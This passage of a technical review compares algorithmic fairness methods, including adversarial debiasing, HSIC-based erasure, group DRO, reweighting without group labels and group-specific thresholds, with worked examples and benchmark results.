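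Gradient reversal has no projection. With the slopes from the earlier example and λ = 0.5, it gives the update (2.5, 1), which helps the adversary. The update hinders the adversary only when λ is above 3. A suitable λ therefore depends on the sizes of the two sets of slopes, which change throughout training.

Beutel and colleagues showed that the adversary's training data determine which fairness criterion the model moves towards. Training the adversary on people with both labels moves the model towards demographic parity, while training it only on people with a positive label moves the model towards equal opportunity. On the Adult dataset, training the adversary only on high earners reduced the gap in true positive rates most, as the theory predicts.

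They also varied the mix of men and women in the adversary's training data. Men make up 67% of the original data, and an adversary trained on equal numbers of each sex narrowed the gaps much more than one trained on the original mix. Results also varied less across ten repeated runs, though accuracy fell further. In most cases, 500 examples with a known sex, or 1.5% of the training data, were enough to have a clear effect. A lender that knows the group of only a few past applicants could therefore train the predictor on all its records and the adversary on those few.

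### What a fresh classifier can still find

If the adversary's accuracy falls to chance, the representation may be free of group information, or it may still contain information that the adversary failed to find. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks on about 160,000 tweets to predict either the sentiment of a removed emoji or whether the tweet had mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to guess the author's race, gender or age. They then froze the representation and trained a new classifier on it, with the same design and data as the adversary. Each group made up half of the data, so chance was 50%.

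| Task | Attribute | Task accuracy without adversary | Task accuracy with adversary | Fresh classifier without adversary | Fresh classifier with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the sentiment task, the training adversary's accuracy at guessing race had fallen to 49.0%, but the fresh classifier was right 56.0% of the time. Adversarial training had removed more than half of the usable signal, although it appeared to have removed all of it. On new tweets from the same collection, the fresh classifier reached 59.7%. It probably does better than the adversary because it has time to learn a fixed representation, whereas the representation keeps changing while the adversary trains.

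Stronger adversaries helped only partly. Five adversaries at once cut the fresh classifier's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but with ten adversaries, or with a λ of 5, the network could not learn the sentiment task. Larger adversaries helped with gender and age but not with race, and no single setting worked best everywhere.

The gender and age results were weaker than they first appeared. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment and tested the fresh classifiers on other people's writing. Accuracy for gender was 52.6% and 50.7% on two new sets of tweets. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, accuracy was close to 50% for both attributes, except for 55.1% for age on blogs. Even without an adversary, the classifiers mostly failed on new sources, so they had probably learned quirks of one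 collection that would not affect decisions about new people.

Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, where the signal had carried over to unseen tweets. But race was an unusually easy case, because the labels came from a method that inferred race partly from the words in the tweets. Both experiments support training a fresh classifier after debiasing and testing it on people from a different source.

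### Removing group information without an adversary

Several recent methods drop the adversary and use HSIC, the kernel measure described earlier, to penalize any dependence between the representation and the group. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, apply HSIC to the output of an already trained language model in many small rounds. They then test whether several kinds of non-linear classifier can guess the group from the result, and report the most successful. On representations from a language model fine-tuned for each task, classifiers could still guess race or gender 12 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier method, but only at roughly chance level after Obliviator.

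Removing that much can greatly reduce accuracy on the main task. In one test, the models predict which of 28 professions a short biography describes, and gender is the protected attribute. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, compare methods at the point where a newly trained classifier can predict gender only about 56% of the time, close to chance. Profession accuracy is then 56% with Obliviator, or 61% if Obliviator can use the profession labels, and about 74% with their own method. Their method compresses the representation and penalizes dependence on gender, while a second network tries to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the person's gender. If the rebuilding is perfect, the compressed version has lost no information except gender.

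This method's guarantee requires perfect reconstruction and exact independence, and it assumes that everything worth keeping is unrelated to the protected attribute. Small violations of that assumption did little harm in a simulation, but the lender's data violate it badly because the groups' base rates differ so much. A representation with no information about the group would lose some of what predicts repayment. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure is "not a fairness guarantee".

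FairSplit, the method of Shkabrii and colleagues, gives the group information somewhere to go. It divides the representation into a Fair Space, which the classifier uses, and a Sensitive Space, which it ignores. Training lowers the HSIC between the group and the Fair Space and raises it in the Sensitive Space. To assign each internal feature j, the method computes

bⱼ = V_group / (V_label + V_group)

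where V_label is how much the feature varies among people with the same label and V_group is how much it varies among people in the same group. A feature with V_label = 2 and V_group = 8 gets 0.8 and goes to the Fair Space, because it tracks the label more closely than the group. A feature with V_label = 9 and V_group = 3 gets 0.25 and goes to the Sensitive Space. In practice, the method averages these values over many batches before applying the cut-off of 0.5.

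On Adult, FairSplit cut the gap in selection rates from 19.4 points to 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across five runs. It narrowed the gap in true positive rates from 9.3 points to 8.2, while the adversarial model and six other fairness methods widened that gap to between 21.8 and 34.2 points. FairSplit ranked people about as well as the adversarial model. However, its selection gap is small only at the usual cut-off. At the worst possible cut-off, the gap was 19.8 points, compared with 16.7 for the adversarial model, so a lender who later changed the cut-off could restore much of the gap.

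FairSplit leaves information about the group in the representation. A newly trained non-linear classifier could still recover sex from the Fair Space 78.5% of the time, compared with 79.1% without debiasing. For a linear classifier, the rate fell from 71.7% to 60.5%. Shkabrii and colleagues' guarantee, which limits the gap in average outputs, accordingly covers only models whose final step is linear. On photographs of celebrities, switching to a non-linear final step widened the selection gap from 18.3 points to 23.1, still far below the 53.7 points without debiasing. A representation can therefore reveal the group even when the decisions made from it are nearly equal across groups, but a new model trained on the same representation would need its own test.

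## Training for the group with the highest error

Penalties, limits and adversaries try to bring the groups closer together. Minimax training has a different aim, which is to make the largest group loss as small as possible, whether or not the groups end up equal:

minimize max(L_A, L_B)

Minimax training minimizes the larger of the two groups' average losses. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) takes its title from this aim. Suppose one model is wrong about 19% of people in each group, and another is wrong about 5% of one group and 18% of the other. A method that equalizes error rates would choose the first model, while minimax training would choose the second because its higher group error rate is 18% rather than 19%.

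Philosophers similarly distinguish equality from priority to the worst off. For someone who values equality in itself, a smaller gap is an improvement even if nobody gains, so critics object that equality can justify making everyone worse off. Someone who gives priority to the worst off cares about closing the gap only when doing so helps the worst off. John Rawls's difference principle, which favours arrangements that do the most for the worst-off group, is the usual inspiration for minimax training. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, apply it by treating accuracy as a resource to share out. They acknowledge that objections to Rawls also apply to their argument, including that the principle is extremely averse to risk and that it protects an abstract worst-off group instead of actual people. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues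 (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, argue that priority suits uses such as health care, where lowering accuracy for well-served patients is often unreasonable.

The two aims overlap in practice. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Alpha and Prejudice* that the worst group's accuracy limits the gap between groups. If that accuracy is 90%, no two groups can differ by more than 10 points.

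### Who counts as worst off

The group with the highest error is not always the group that the decisions harm most. The invented lender's baseline model misclassifies 24% of applicants in group A and 18% in group B. Minimax training would therefore concentrate on group A, even though its approval rate is already three times group B's. Similarly, the baseline model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Adult census data was less accurate for men than for women, so men were the worst-off group by this measure.

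Engineers can change this by defining groups by outcome as well. Of the lender's four combinations of group and outcome, people in group B who repaid have by far the highest error rate, with 46.7% of them refused a loan. Lowering group B's cut-off to 30% cuts that rate to 20%. Defaulters in group A then have the highest error rate, as 30% of them get a loan.

### Group distributionally robust optimization

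The standard training method is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, in the version set out by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It needs the group of every training record but not of new applicants. Each group g has a weight q_g. The weights start out equal and always add up to 1. Each training step goes as follows:

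1. Compute the average loss L_g of each group on the current batch.
2. Multiply each weight q_g by e^(ηL_g), where η is a step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step to lower the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, with weights of 0.5 each and η = 1. The multipliers are e^0.2 = 1.22 and e^0.6 = 1.82, so the new weights are 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed the same, the next step would give 0.31 and 0.69. Once the second group's loss falls below the first group's, weight starts to shift back to the first group. Training ends after a set number of passes through the data, or at the point where the worst-performing group had its best results on held-out records.

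When the loss is convex, averaging the models from T training steps gives a model whose worst-group loss approaches the lowest possible value, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. This guarantee does not apply to deep networks. The method adds less than 5% to computing time.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on two sets of images. For the first, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, and the network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matched the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 images showed a waterbird on land. The second was the set of celebrity photographs that Veldanda and colleagues used, with the same task of identifying blond hair. Its 162,770 training images included 1,387 of blond men. The groups were the four combinations of bird type and background in the first set, and of hair color and sex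 in the second.

| Training | Birds, average | Birds, worst group | Celebrities, average | Celebrities, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, default settings | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong L2 penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty, adjusted for group size | 93.7% | 90.5% | 93.4% | 87.8% |

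With default settings, group DRO did not reduce the error for blond men. As with fixed weights, the problem in large networks is that all the group losses are close to zero once the network fits every training image.

Strong regularization solves this problem by preventing the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues raised the L2 penalty on large parameters from 0.0001 to 1.0 for the bird dataset and 0.1 for the celebrity dataset. The network then made some errors in training, and the training method determined which groups they occurred in. Ordinary training made more errors on the rare groups, so its worst-group accuracy fell even lower, while group DRO kept errors on those groups low. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

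The size adjustment adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the engineer chooses. This compensates for small groups doing worse on new data than in training. With C = 2, it adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. On the bird data, the adjustment raised accuracy by 5.9 points for the worst group but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points.

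Fixed weights that counted every group equally came fairly close to group DRO, with worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on the birds and 83.3% on the celebrities, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO after a wider search of settings. The gap was larger on a third task, MultiNLI, in which the model has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue. Group DRO reached 77.7% in the worst group, ordinary training 66.4% and fixed weights 64.8%. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses, some set of weights would match group DRO, but finding it requires solving the group DRO problem first. For other losses, such weights may not exist.

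### Throwing data away, or retraining one layer

Two simpler methods soon came close to these results. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) cut every group down to the size of the smallest, then trained the model normally. For the birds, that leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. They compared this with other methods on Sagawa and colleagues' three tasks and on CivilComments. In CivilComments, a model has to detect toxic online comments, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are a misleading clue. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

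| Method | Birds | Celebrities | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal group weights | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Equal groups by discarding data | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Discarding data came within 1.7 points of group DRO on average, and each pass through the data took about a seventh of the time. It also depended much less on regularization. With only weak regularization, its average fell by 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for equal weights. This fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that removing examples has a lasting effect on a network when weighting them does not. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can help a linear classifier when the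 features include extreme values. A large group tends to contain more extreme examples than a small one, and these can shift the classifier's boundary to the wrong place.

Ordinary training also did far better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' tests, by about 22 points on the birds and 32 on the celebrities. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Much of group DRO's original advantage on the images therefore probably came from comparison with a poorly tuned baseline. Poor tuning explains its lead on MultiNLI less easily. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading words affect only a small share of the sentences there, so discarding most of the data hurts more than it helps.

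In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested an ordinary network trained on images in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy in the worst group was only 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy rose to 94%. The network could recognize the birds, but its last layer relied too heavily on the background.

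They therefore kept the trained network, discarded its last layer and trained a new one on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on the birds, 88.3% on the celebrities, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments, compared with published figures for group DRO of 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%. Retraining one layer needs group labels only for the held-out set, so it is more practical for a lender that knows the group of few past applicants.

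Recent comparisons show no clear winner. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected models more than last-layer retraining did, probably because it can change every layer. However, group DRO took longer to train, and on one artificial data set it lowered accuracy for the majority. Other comparisons are weaker evidence because they reuse old figures. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) copies all its group DRO results from earlier papers, including the 2019 results on the bird and celebrity data sets. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) takes its chest X-ray figures from an existing benchmark, in which group DRO reached 74.5% in the worst group and 78.9% on average.

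High worst-group accuracy may also depend on the makeup of the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species in the minority group between training and testing, and most methods did noticeably worse. In a similar test on the celebrity data, one method that had done very well on the original data saw its worst-group accuracy fall by about 34.7%.

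Most of this evidence comes from classifying birds, hair colour and sentences. *FAST-CAD* (2025) is closer to a decision about people, because it trains a model to diagnose strokes. It uses both group DRO and an adversary across 12 subgroups of patients. The largest gap between subgroups fell from 12.8% to 2.3% during training, but the result doesn't show how much group DRO contributed because the model was trained with both methods.

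### When nobody recorded the groups

Many lenders have no record of their applicants' ethnicity, and some may not legally ask. Several methods therefore look for badly served people without group labels. Hashimoto and colleagues give extra weight to every example with a high loss, by minimizing the average of

max(0, ℓ − t)²

where ℓ is the loss on an example and t is a threshold. With t = 0.2, an example with a loss of 0.1 has no influence on training, and one with a loss of 0.9 has seven times the influence of one with a loss of 0.3. If the engineer knows the smallest group's share of the population, a suitable threshold guarantees a limit on the loss of every group at least that large, whoever its members are.

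Hashimoto and colleagues were concerned with services that people can leave. A speech recognizer that works badly for a minority accent loses those users, so the next round of training has less data from them and the service gets worse. To study this, the researchers trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets and paid 1,000 online workers to retype tweets with the systems' help. Some workers got tweets in African-American English, the minority dialect in the simulation. In a simulation of repeated retraining based on the workers' answers, the researchers' method raised the median satisfaction of minority users from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. The workers were only copying the dialect, so the result is indirect. The researchers call the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it protects may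 not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

Lahoti and colleagues use an adversary to find regions of the data where the model makes many errors. The adversary takes each person's features and recorded label and gives that person a number f between 0 and 1. Each person's weight is 1 + nf/Σf, where n is the number of people, and the adversary is trained to make the weighted loss as large as possible. With four people and values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. In their experiments a linear adversary worked best. It can pick out people with, say, low incomes and a positive label, but not scattered individuals. On data about income, law school and reoffending, the method improved the ranking of cases in the worst-off group, and on two of the three it also improved the overall ranking.

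*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a first model briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and then trains a second model on data that repeats those examples many times. On the celebrity images, the first model misclassified 94.7% of the blond men, who made up 9.4% of its errors but only 0.9% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 81.1% on the celebrity images and from 72.6% to 86.7% on the bird images. Over four tasks, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. In the later tests by Idrissi and colleagues, however, its worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1%, only slightly above the 73.5% for ordinary training. Simply balancing the class labels, which also uses group labels only to choose the settings, reached 76.2%.

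Intrinsic reweighting, a method from Li and colleagues at Singapore's research agency, A*STAR, uses gradients as well as losses. The agency described it in *F(AI)rness without the full picture* (2026). In each batch, the method selects the examples with the highest losses, as many as the smallest group is expected to contribute, and averages their gradients. It then weights every example by how closely its gradient aligns with that average. Suppose the average gradient is (2, 1) and three examples have gradients of (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying each example's entries by the matching entries of the average and adding the results gives 3, 1 and −1. The method replaces the negative value with zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1, so the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. An example with a low loss can therefore get a high weight if learning from it would help the people the model serves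 worst.

The next table gives the worst-group accuracy in Li and colleagues' tests. Blind Pareto Fairness is an earlier method that gives higher losses more weight, and the last column is for a minimax method that uses the true groups in training.

| Data set | Hashimoto and colleagues' method | Blind Pareto Fairness | Intrinsic reweighting | Method with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 69.7% | 76.9% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
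| Law school | 56.1% | 75.9% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| COMPAS | 47.7% | 56.4% | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Celebrities | 45.9% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.6% |

Intrinsic reweighting came within 1.4 points of the method that uses group labels on every data set. But the comparison doesn't include an ordinary model, so it doesn't show how much any of these methods gained. Intrinsic reweighting also needs a separate gradient for every example, which takes a lot of computation in large networks. On the celebrity images, Li and colleagues used only the last few layers, and A*STAR lists computing demands among the problems its researchers are still working on. *Grad2Fair* (2026), which deals with data about people linked in networks, reports that the gradients of different groups can differ clearly among the examples a model gets wrong, which gives some support to the idea behind intrinsic reweighting.

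### Wrong labels look like badly served people

All these methods treat a large loss as the model's error, but the record may be wrong instead. The 40 people in group B whose loan payments were lost through a clerical error are labeled 0, even though they repaid. If the model correctly gives one of them a score of 80%, the squared loss is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. With the right label, it would be (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Hashimoto and colleagues' method with t = 0.2 would ignore the correct record but give the false one a large weight, which lowers the scores of similar people who also repay. Training twice would make many copies of the false record.

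A linear adversary is less vulnerable to scattered errors because it can't single them out, but Lahoti and colleagues still found that their method performed worse when labels were noisy. Li and colleagues offer a version that first removes examples whose gradients are unlike any others. On COMPAS, this raised overall accuracy only from 66.3% to 66.9%, which is within the variation between runs. It can also remove members of a very small group, since they can look like outliers too.

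Neither remedy should help much when label errors follow a pattern. If police record more arrests in one neighbourhood, the false labels cluster in the data, just as examples from a badly served group would. Knowing which group each example belongs to doesn't solve this either. When one group's labels are wrong more often, its loss stays high whatever the model predicts, and group DRO keeps giving that group more weight.

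### Choosing the settings still takes group labels

Methods that train without group labels usually need some to choose their settings, such as when to stop. When Liu and colleagues tuned their method for average accuracy on held-out data instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on the bird data and from 81.1% to 40.6% on the celebrity data. Idrissi and colleagues found drops of 10 to 24 points for all seven methods they tested, including group DRO, and concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Average accuracy is a poor guide because it can stay almost the same when worst-group accuracy changes a lot. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that changing how the training data balanced the labels usually had little effect on average accuracy but a large effect on worst-group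 accuracy.

On the birds, training twice worked as well as before with only 119 labelled images for tuning, but worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0% with half as many. Kirichenko and colleagues argue for training on such labels, for example by retraining the last layer, instead of using them only to choose settings.

Some methods don't use individual group labels. GEORGE, from 2020, clusters the examples by the network's internal features, applies group DRO to the clusters and picks the model that does best in the worst cluster. This protects a real group only if the clusters resemble it. Intrinsic reweighting needs an estimate of the smallest group's share, which Li and colleagues calculated from the true groups in their tests. For real use, they suggest a survey in which each person tosses a coin, answers truthfully on tails, and on heads lets a second toss decide the answer. If 30% of people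 say they belong to the group, the true share is about 2 × 30% − 50% = 10%, and no answer reveals anyone's group with certainty.

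## How debiased models are tested and how the methods compare

Developers ran most of the tests described so far on their own methods, and they chose the data, the settings and the competing methods. Those choices affect the results. For example, much of group DRO's lead on images disappeared when Idrissi and colleagues tuned ordinary training carefully. In the larger comparisons that now exist, group-specific thresholds do better than one might expect from such a simple method.

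### What a sound test needs

A sound test measures the gap on people the model has never seen. Engineers usually split the records into three parts: one to train the model, one to choose its settings and cut-offs, and one to measure the result. The gap can be much smaller on the training records than on new ones, as it was for the hair-colour network that Deng and colleagues trained under a limit. Choosing settings on the final test records also makes a method look better than it is, especially if it has many settings to choose from.

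The measured gap needs an interval around it, because a test set is only a sample. Suppose the test set contains 200 people from each group who repaid, and the model approves 80% of them in group A and 75% in group B. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.75 × 0.25/200) = 0.042

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the estimated gap is 5 points, give or take 8. The true gap could be as large as 13 points, or group B could be ahead by as much as 3. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, and a margin of 2 points would take about 3,300 repayers in each group.

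The smaller group usually determines the margin. If the invented lender holds back a quarter of its 1,000 records, the test set has about 90 repayers from group A and 30 from group B. The baseline model's gap of 26.7 points then has a margin of 20 points. Even unlimited test records from group A would only reduce the margin to 18 points.

Reporting only the size of a gap, and not its direction, also distorts the results, because chance differences in either direction count as positive. If a model approves exactly 80% of repayers in both groups, tests with 200 repayers from each group will still show an average gap of about 3 points. A method that reduces the measured gap to 3 points may therefore have removed the real gap entirely.

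A fair comparison also needs each method's whole trade-off curve between accuracy and the gap, because a single point on each curve may not show which method is better. For example, a model with 84% accuracy and a gap of 8 points is neither better nor worse than one with 82% and 3 points. Each curve should at least beat random refusal. The lender can halve its gap in true positive rates, from 26.7 points to 13.3, by refusing a random half of all applicants and applying its model to the rest. This benefits nobody and lowers accuracy from 78.4% to 65.2%.

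A test should repeat the training with different random seeds and different splits of the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues, which found that the results of debiasing methods were sensitive to how the data were split. It also notes that researchers keep reusing the same few data sets, most often COMPAS, Adult and German Credit.

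### How much of the gap is luck

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied how far a model's decisions depend on which records are in its training data. They trained 100 logistic regression models on different random samples of the COMPAS training records. All 100 models made the same prediction for one defendant in the test set, but they split evenly on another. The second defendant's prediction would therefore depend on which model a court used.

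They measured this with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person. If B models include B₁ that predict yes and B₀ that predict no, it is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

With 101 models, a split of 80 to 21 gives 0.67, and an even split gives the minimum, about 0.5. For random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people in the test set had values below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the models split almost evenly.

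The gap between groups varies from model to model too. Cooper and colleagues averaged the error rates of many logistic regression models on COMPAS and found false positive rates of 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants. The gap was 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8 across ten splits. Across nearly all their data sets and types of model, the groups' error rates were equal or nearly equal before debiasing. Adult was one of two exceptions, with a gap of 6.3 points between the false negative rates for men and women.

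They also built a combined model that takes a majority vote and gives no prediction when self-consistency is below 0.75. On COMPAS, its gap in false positive rates was between 1.8 and 3 points, depending on the version. But these figures leave out everyone for whom the model gave no prediction, and someone would still have to decide those cases. With random forests, they would be almost half of the COMPAS test set.

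Cooper and colleagues conclude that debiasing methods are often unnecessary on these benchmarks, but this is too strong for a lender or court that uses a single model. Averaging over many models lets gaps in opposite directions cancel, while people judged by one model are subject to that model's gap, whether it came from biased records or from chance. The result is more damaging to studies in which researchers train a few models, find a gap and credit a new method with removing it, because if the gap arose by chance, training the same model again might also have removed it.

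### A benchmark of training methods

The largest comparison of training methods is the Fair Fairness Benchmark (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023, *FFB*), which covers 45,079 training runs on 14 data sets. They noted that earlier debiasing papers reported accuracies on Adult that differed by 17 points, with the lowest at about 68%, partly because researchers prepare and split the data differently. That gap is larger than the accuracy most debiasing methods lose, so nobody can rank methods by comparing numbers from separate papers.

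Han and colleagues then checked whether each data set had a stable bias to remove. They trained ordinary models ten times with different splits and seeds. The table shows some of the average gaps, in percentage points, with their standard deviations.

| Data set | Attribute | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs (attractiveness) | Sex | 52.4 ± 1.3 | 35.5 ± 1.8 |
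| Adult | Sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 2.9 |
| German Credit | Age | 12.2 ± 6.0 | 8.3 ± 6.1 |
| Bank marketing | Age | 10.9 ± 4.3 | 6.2 ± 4.9 |
| KDD Census (income) | Race | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| US census (moving house) | Sex | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

They advise against using the last four datasets for testing. German Credit has only 1,000 records, and its selection gap could easily be 18 points in one run and 6 in the next, so a useless method could seem to cut the gap by two-thirds.

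COMPAS passed their check, with an average gap in true positive rates of 20 points between racial groups, but Cooper and colleagues found a gap of 2 points. Both figures could be right, because the two teams measured different error rates and may have prepared the data differently. Still, the figures lead to opposite conclusions about whether COMPAS is a useful test.

The benchmark covers penalties on the difference in average scores, the Prejudice Remover, the HSIC penalty and two adversarial methods. To combine results from different data sets, Han and colleagues divided each model's accuracy and gap between groups by those of an ordinary model on the same data. The HSIC penalty gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness overall. It did particularly well on tabular data, but both its accuracy and its fairness were weaker on images.

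For most methods, a higher setting reliably meant a smaller gap. The standard adversarial method's results were too scattered for an engineer to use the setting to aim for a particular gap. Shkabrii and colleagues' adversarial runs on the Adult dataset also varied widely.

On tabular data and images, the gap also varied more between runs than accuracy did throughout training. An engineer who stops training once accuracy settles may therefore end up with a model whose gap is unusually small or large. Han and colleagues got stable results by cutting the training step size tenfold at regular intervals and stopping once it was tiny.

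This benchmark can rank training methods, but it doesn't compare them with group-specific thresholds. A method could rank first and still do no better than an ordinary model with a separate cut-off for each group.

### Unprocessing, and the case for thresholds

Cruz and Hardt (2023) made that comparison with 11,000 trained models in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. The test was not neutral, because Moritz Hardt had helped introduce the thresholds method in 2016. However, he and Cruz searched widely for the best settings of the rival methods and published their code and results.

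They argue that two mistakes had made thresholds look worse than they are. One is comparing methods that leave different gaps between the groups' error rates. Standard software sets thresholds to make these rates exactly equal, while most training methods leave some gap. In the lender's case, thresholds that equalize true positive rates give 76.8% accuracy. A training method that reached 77.6% with a gap of 13.3 points would not be a better method, because the lender could get the same result from thresholds by approving group B's middle band half the time.

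The other mistake is comparing methods built on different models. If a researcher debiases a strong model and compares it with thresholds on a weak one, the strong model may do better for reasons unrelated to fairness. Cruz and Hardt correct for this by unprocessing, which means taking a debiased model and setting cut-offs for each group that maximize accuracy, ignoring the gap. The result shows how good the model's scores are without the fairness requirement.

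For example, with group as an input, the lender's reweighted model gives group B's middle band a score of 58.9%, above the 50% cut-off, so the lender approves that band. Only 40% of the band repaid, so unprocessing raises group B's cut-off to, say, 70%, and the lender refuses the band again. Accuracy returns to the baseline's 78.4%. Reweighting had moved the scores without improving how they rank people, so the lender could have reached the same decisions by adjusting the baseline's cut-offs.

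The main experiment used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, such as income and employment, with between 0.6 million and 2.3 million records each. The groups were the four largest racial categories in the data. Cruz and Hardt defined the gap as the largest difference between any two groups in either true or false positive rates. For each task, they did the following:

1. Train 1,000 models, 50 from each of 20 combinations of model type and debiasing method, with randomly chosen settings. Some combinations had no debiasing.
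2. Unprocess every model on a separate part of the data.
3. Select the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing.
4. Find the most accurate thresholds for that one model at each permitted gap, from zero upwards in steps of 1 point.
5. Compare the resulting trade-off curve with all 1,000 original models on new data.

The thresholds matched or beat every other model on all five tasks, within the 95% confidence intervals. The result also held with only the two largest racial groups, which made the problem easier. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points with four groups and 16 with two. Tests on a survey of medical spending gave the same result.

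Of the other methods, the reductions method and FairGBM did best. FairGBM adds fairness limits to gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees. Methods that altered the data before training did poorly. The reductions method with exponentiated-gradient updates took about ten times as long to train as the model it was built on, while setting thresholds added little time.

The result is less damaging to training methods because, on three of the five tasks, the model with the most accurate scores had itself been debiased. Two of these models used a method that removes correlations with race from the features, and one used grid search. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may benefit from the extra computing they use. Other researchers have found that fairness requirements can help a model learn from noisy labels. Either way, the experiment supports applying thresholds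 to the most accurate scores available, which don't always come from an ordinary model.

The choice of comparison methods also matters. The experiment did not include the HSIC penalty that performed best on the FFB benchmark, or any adversarial method. Defrance and colleagues point out that researchers usually compare new methods with a small set of older ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019. They also doubt that a general ranking is possible, because what counts as bias depends so much on the application.

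### Why thresholds are hard to beat

A 2016 theorem by Hardt and colleagues predicts most of this. It shows that no method of reaching equalized odds does better than applying thresholds to the best possible scores. If a model's scores are close to the best possible scores in squared loss, applying thresholds to them gives close to the best result.

Suppose the scores are perfect, so that each equals the person's true chance of repaying given everything the lender knows. If the lender approves half of the people in group B who score 40%, then on average 40% of those approved will repay, whichever half it picks. Using their other features can't improve on that, so a rule that uses only the score and the group can match the true and false positive rates of any other rule. The best rules of this kind approve people who score above a cut-off, choosing randomly between two cut-offs where necessary.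 If the scores are slightly wrong, the lender loses only a little accuracy.

When the scores are far from the best possible, thresholds can do badly. Suppose a lender can afford only one of two credit checks. The first is correct for 98% of people in group A and 60% in group B. The second is correct for 80% in both. Within each group, each check is as accurate for people who repay as for people who default. With 600 applicants from A and 400 from B, the first check is correct 82.8% of the time overall, so ordinary training chooses it. Thresholds can then achieve equalized odds only by making decisions for group A as inaccurate as those for group B, which lowers overall accuracy to 60%. Training under an equalized odds limit would choose the second check and reach 80%.

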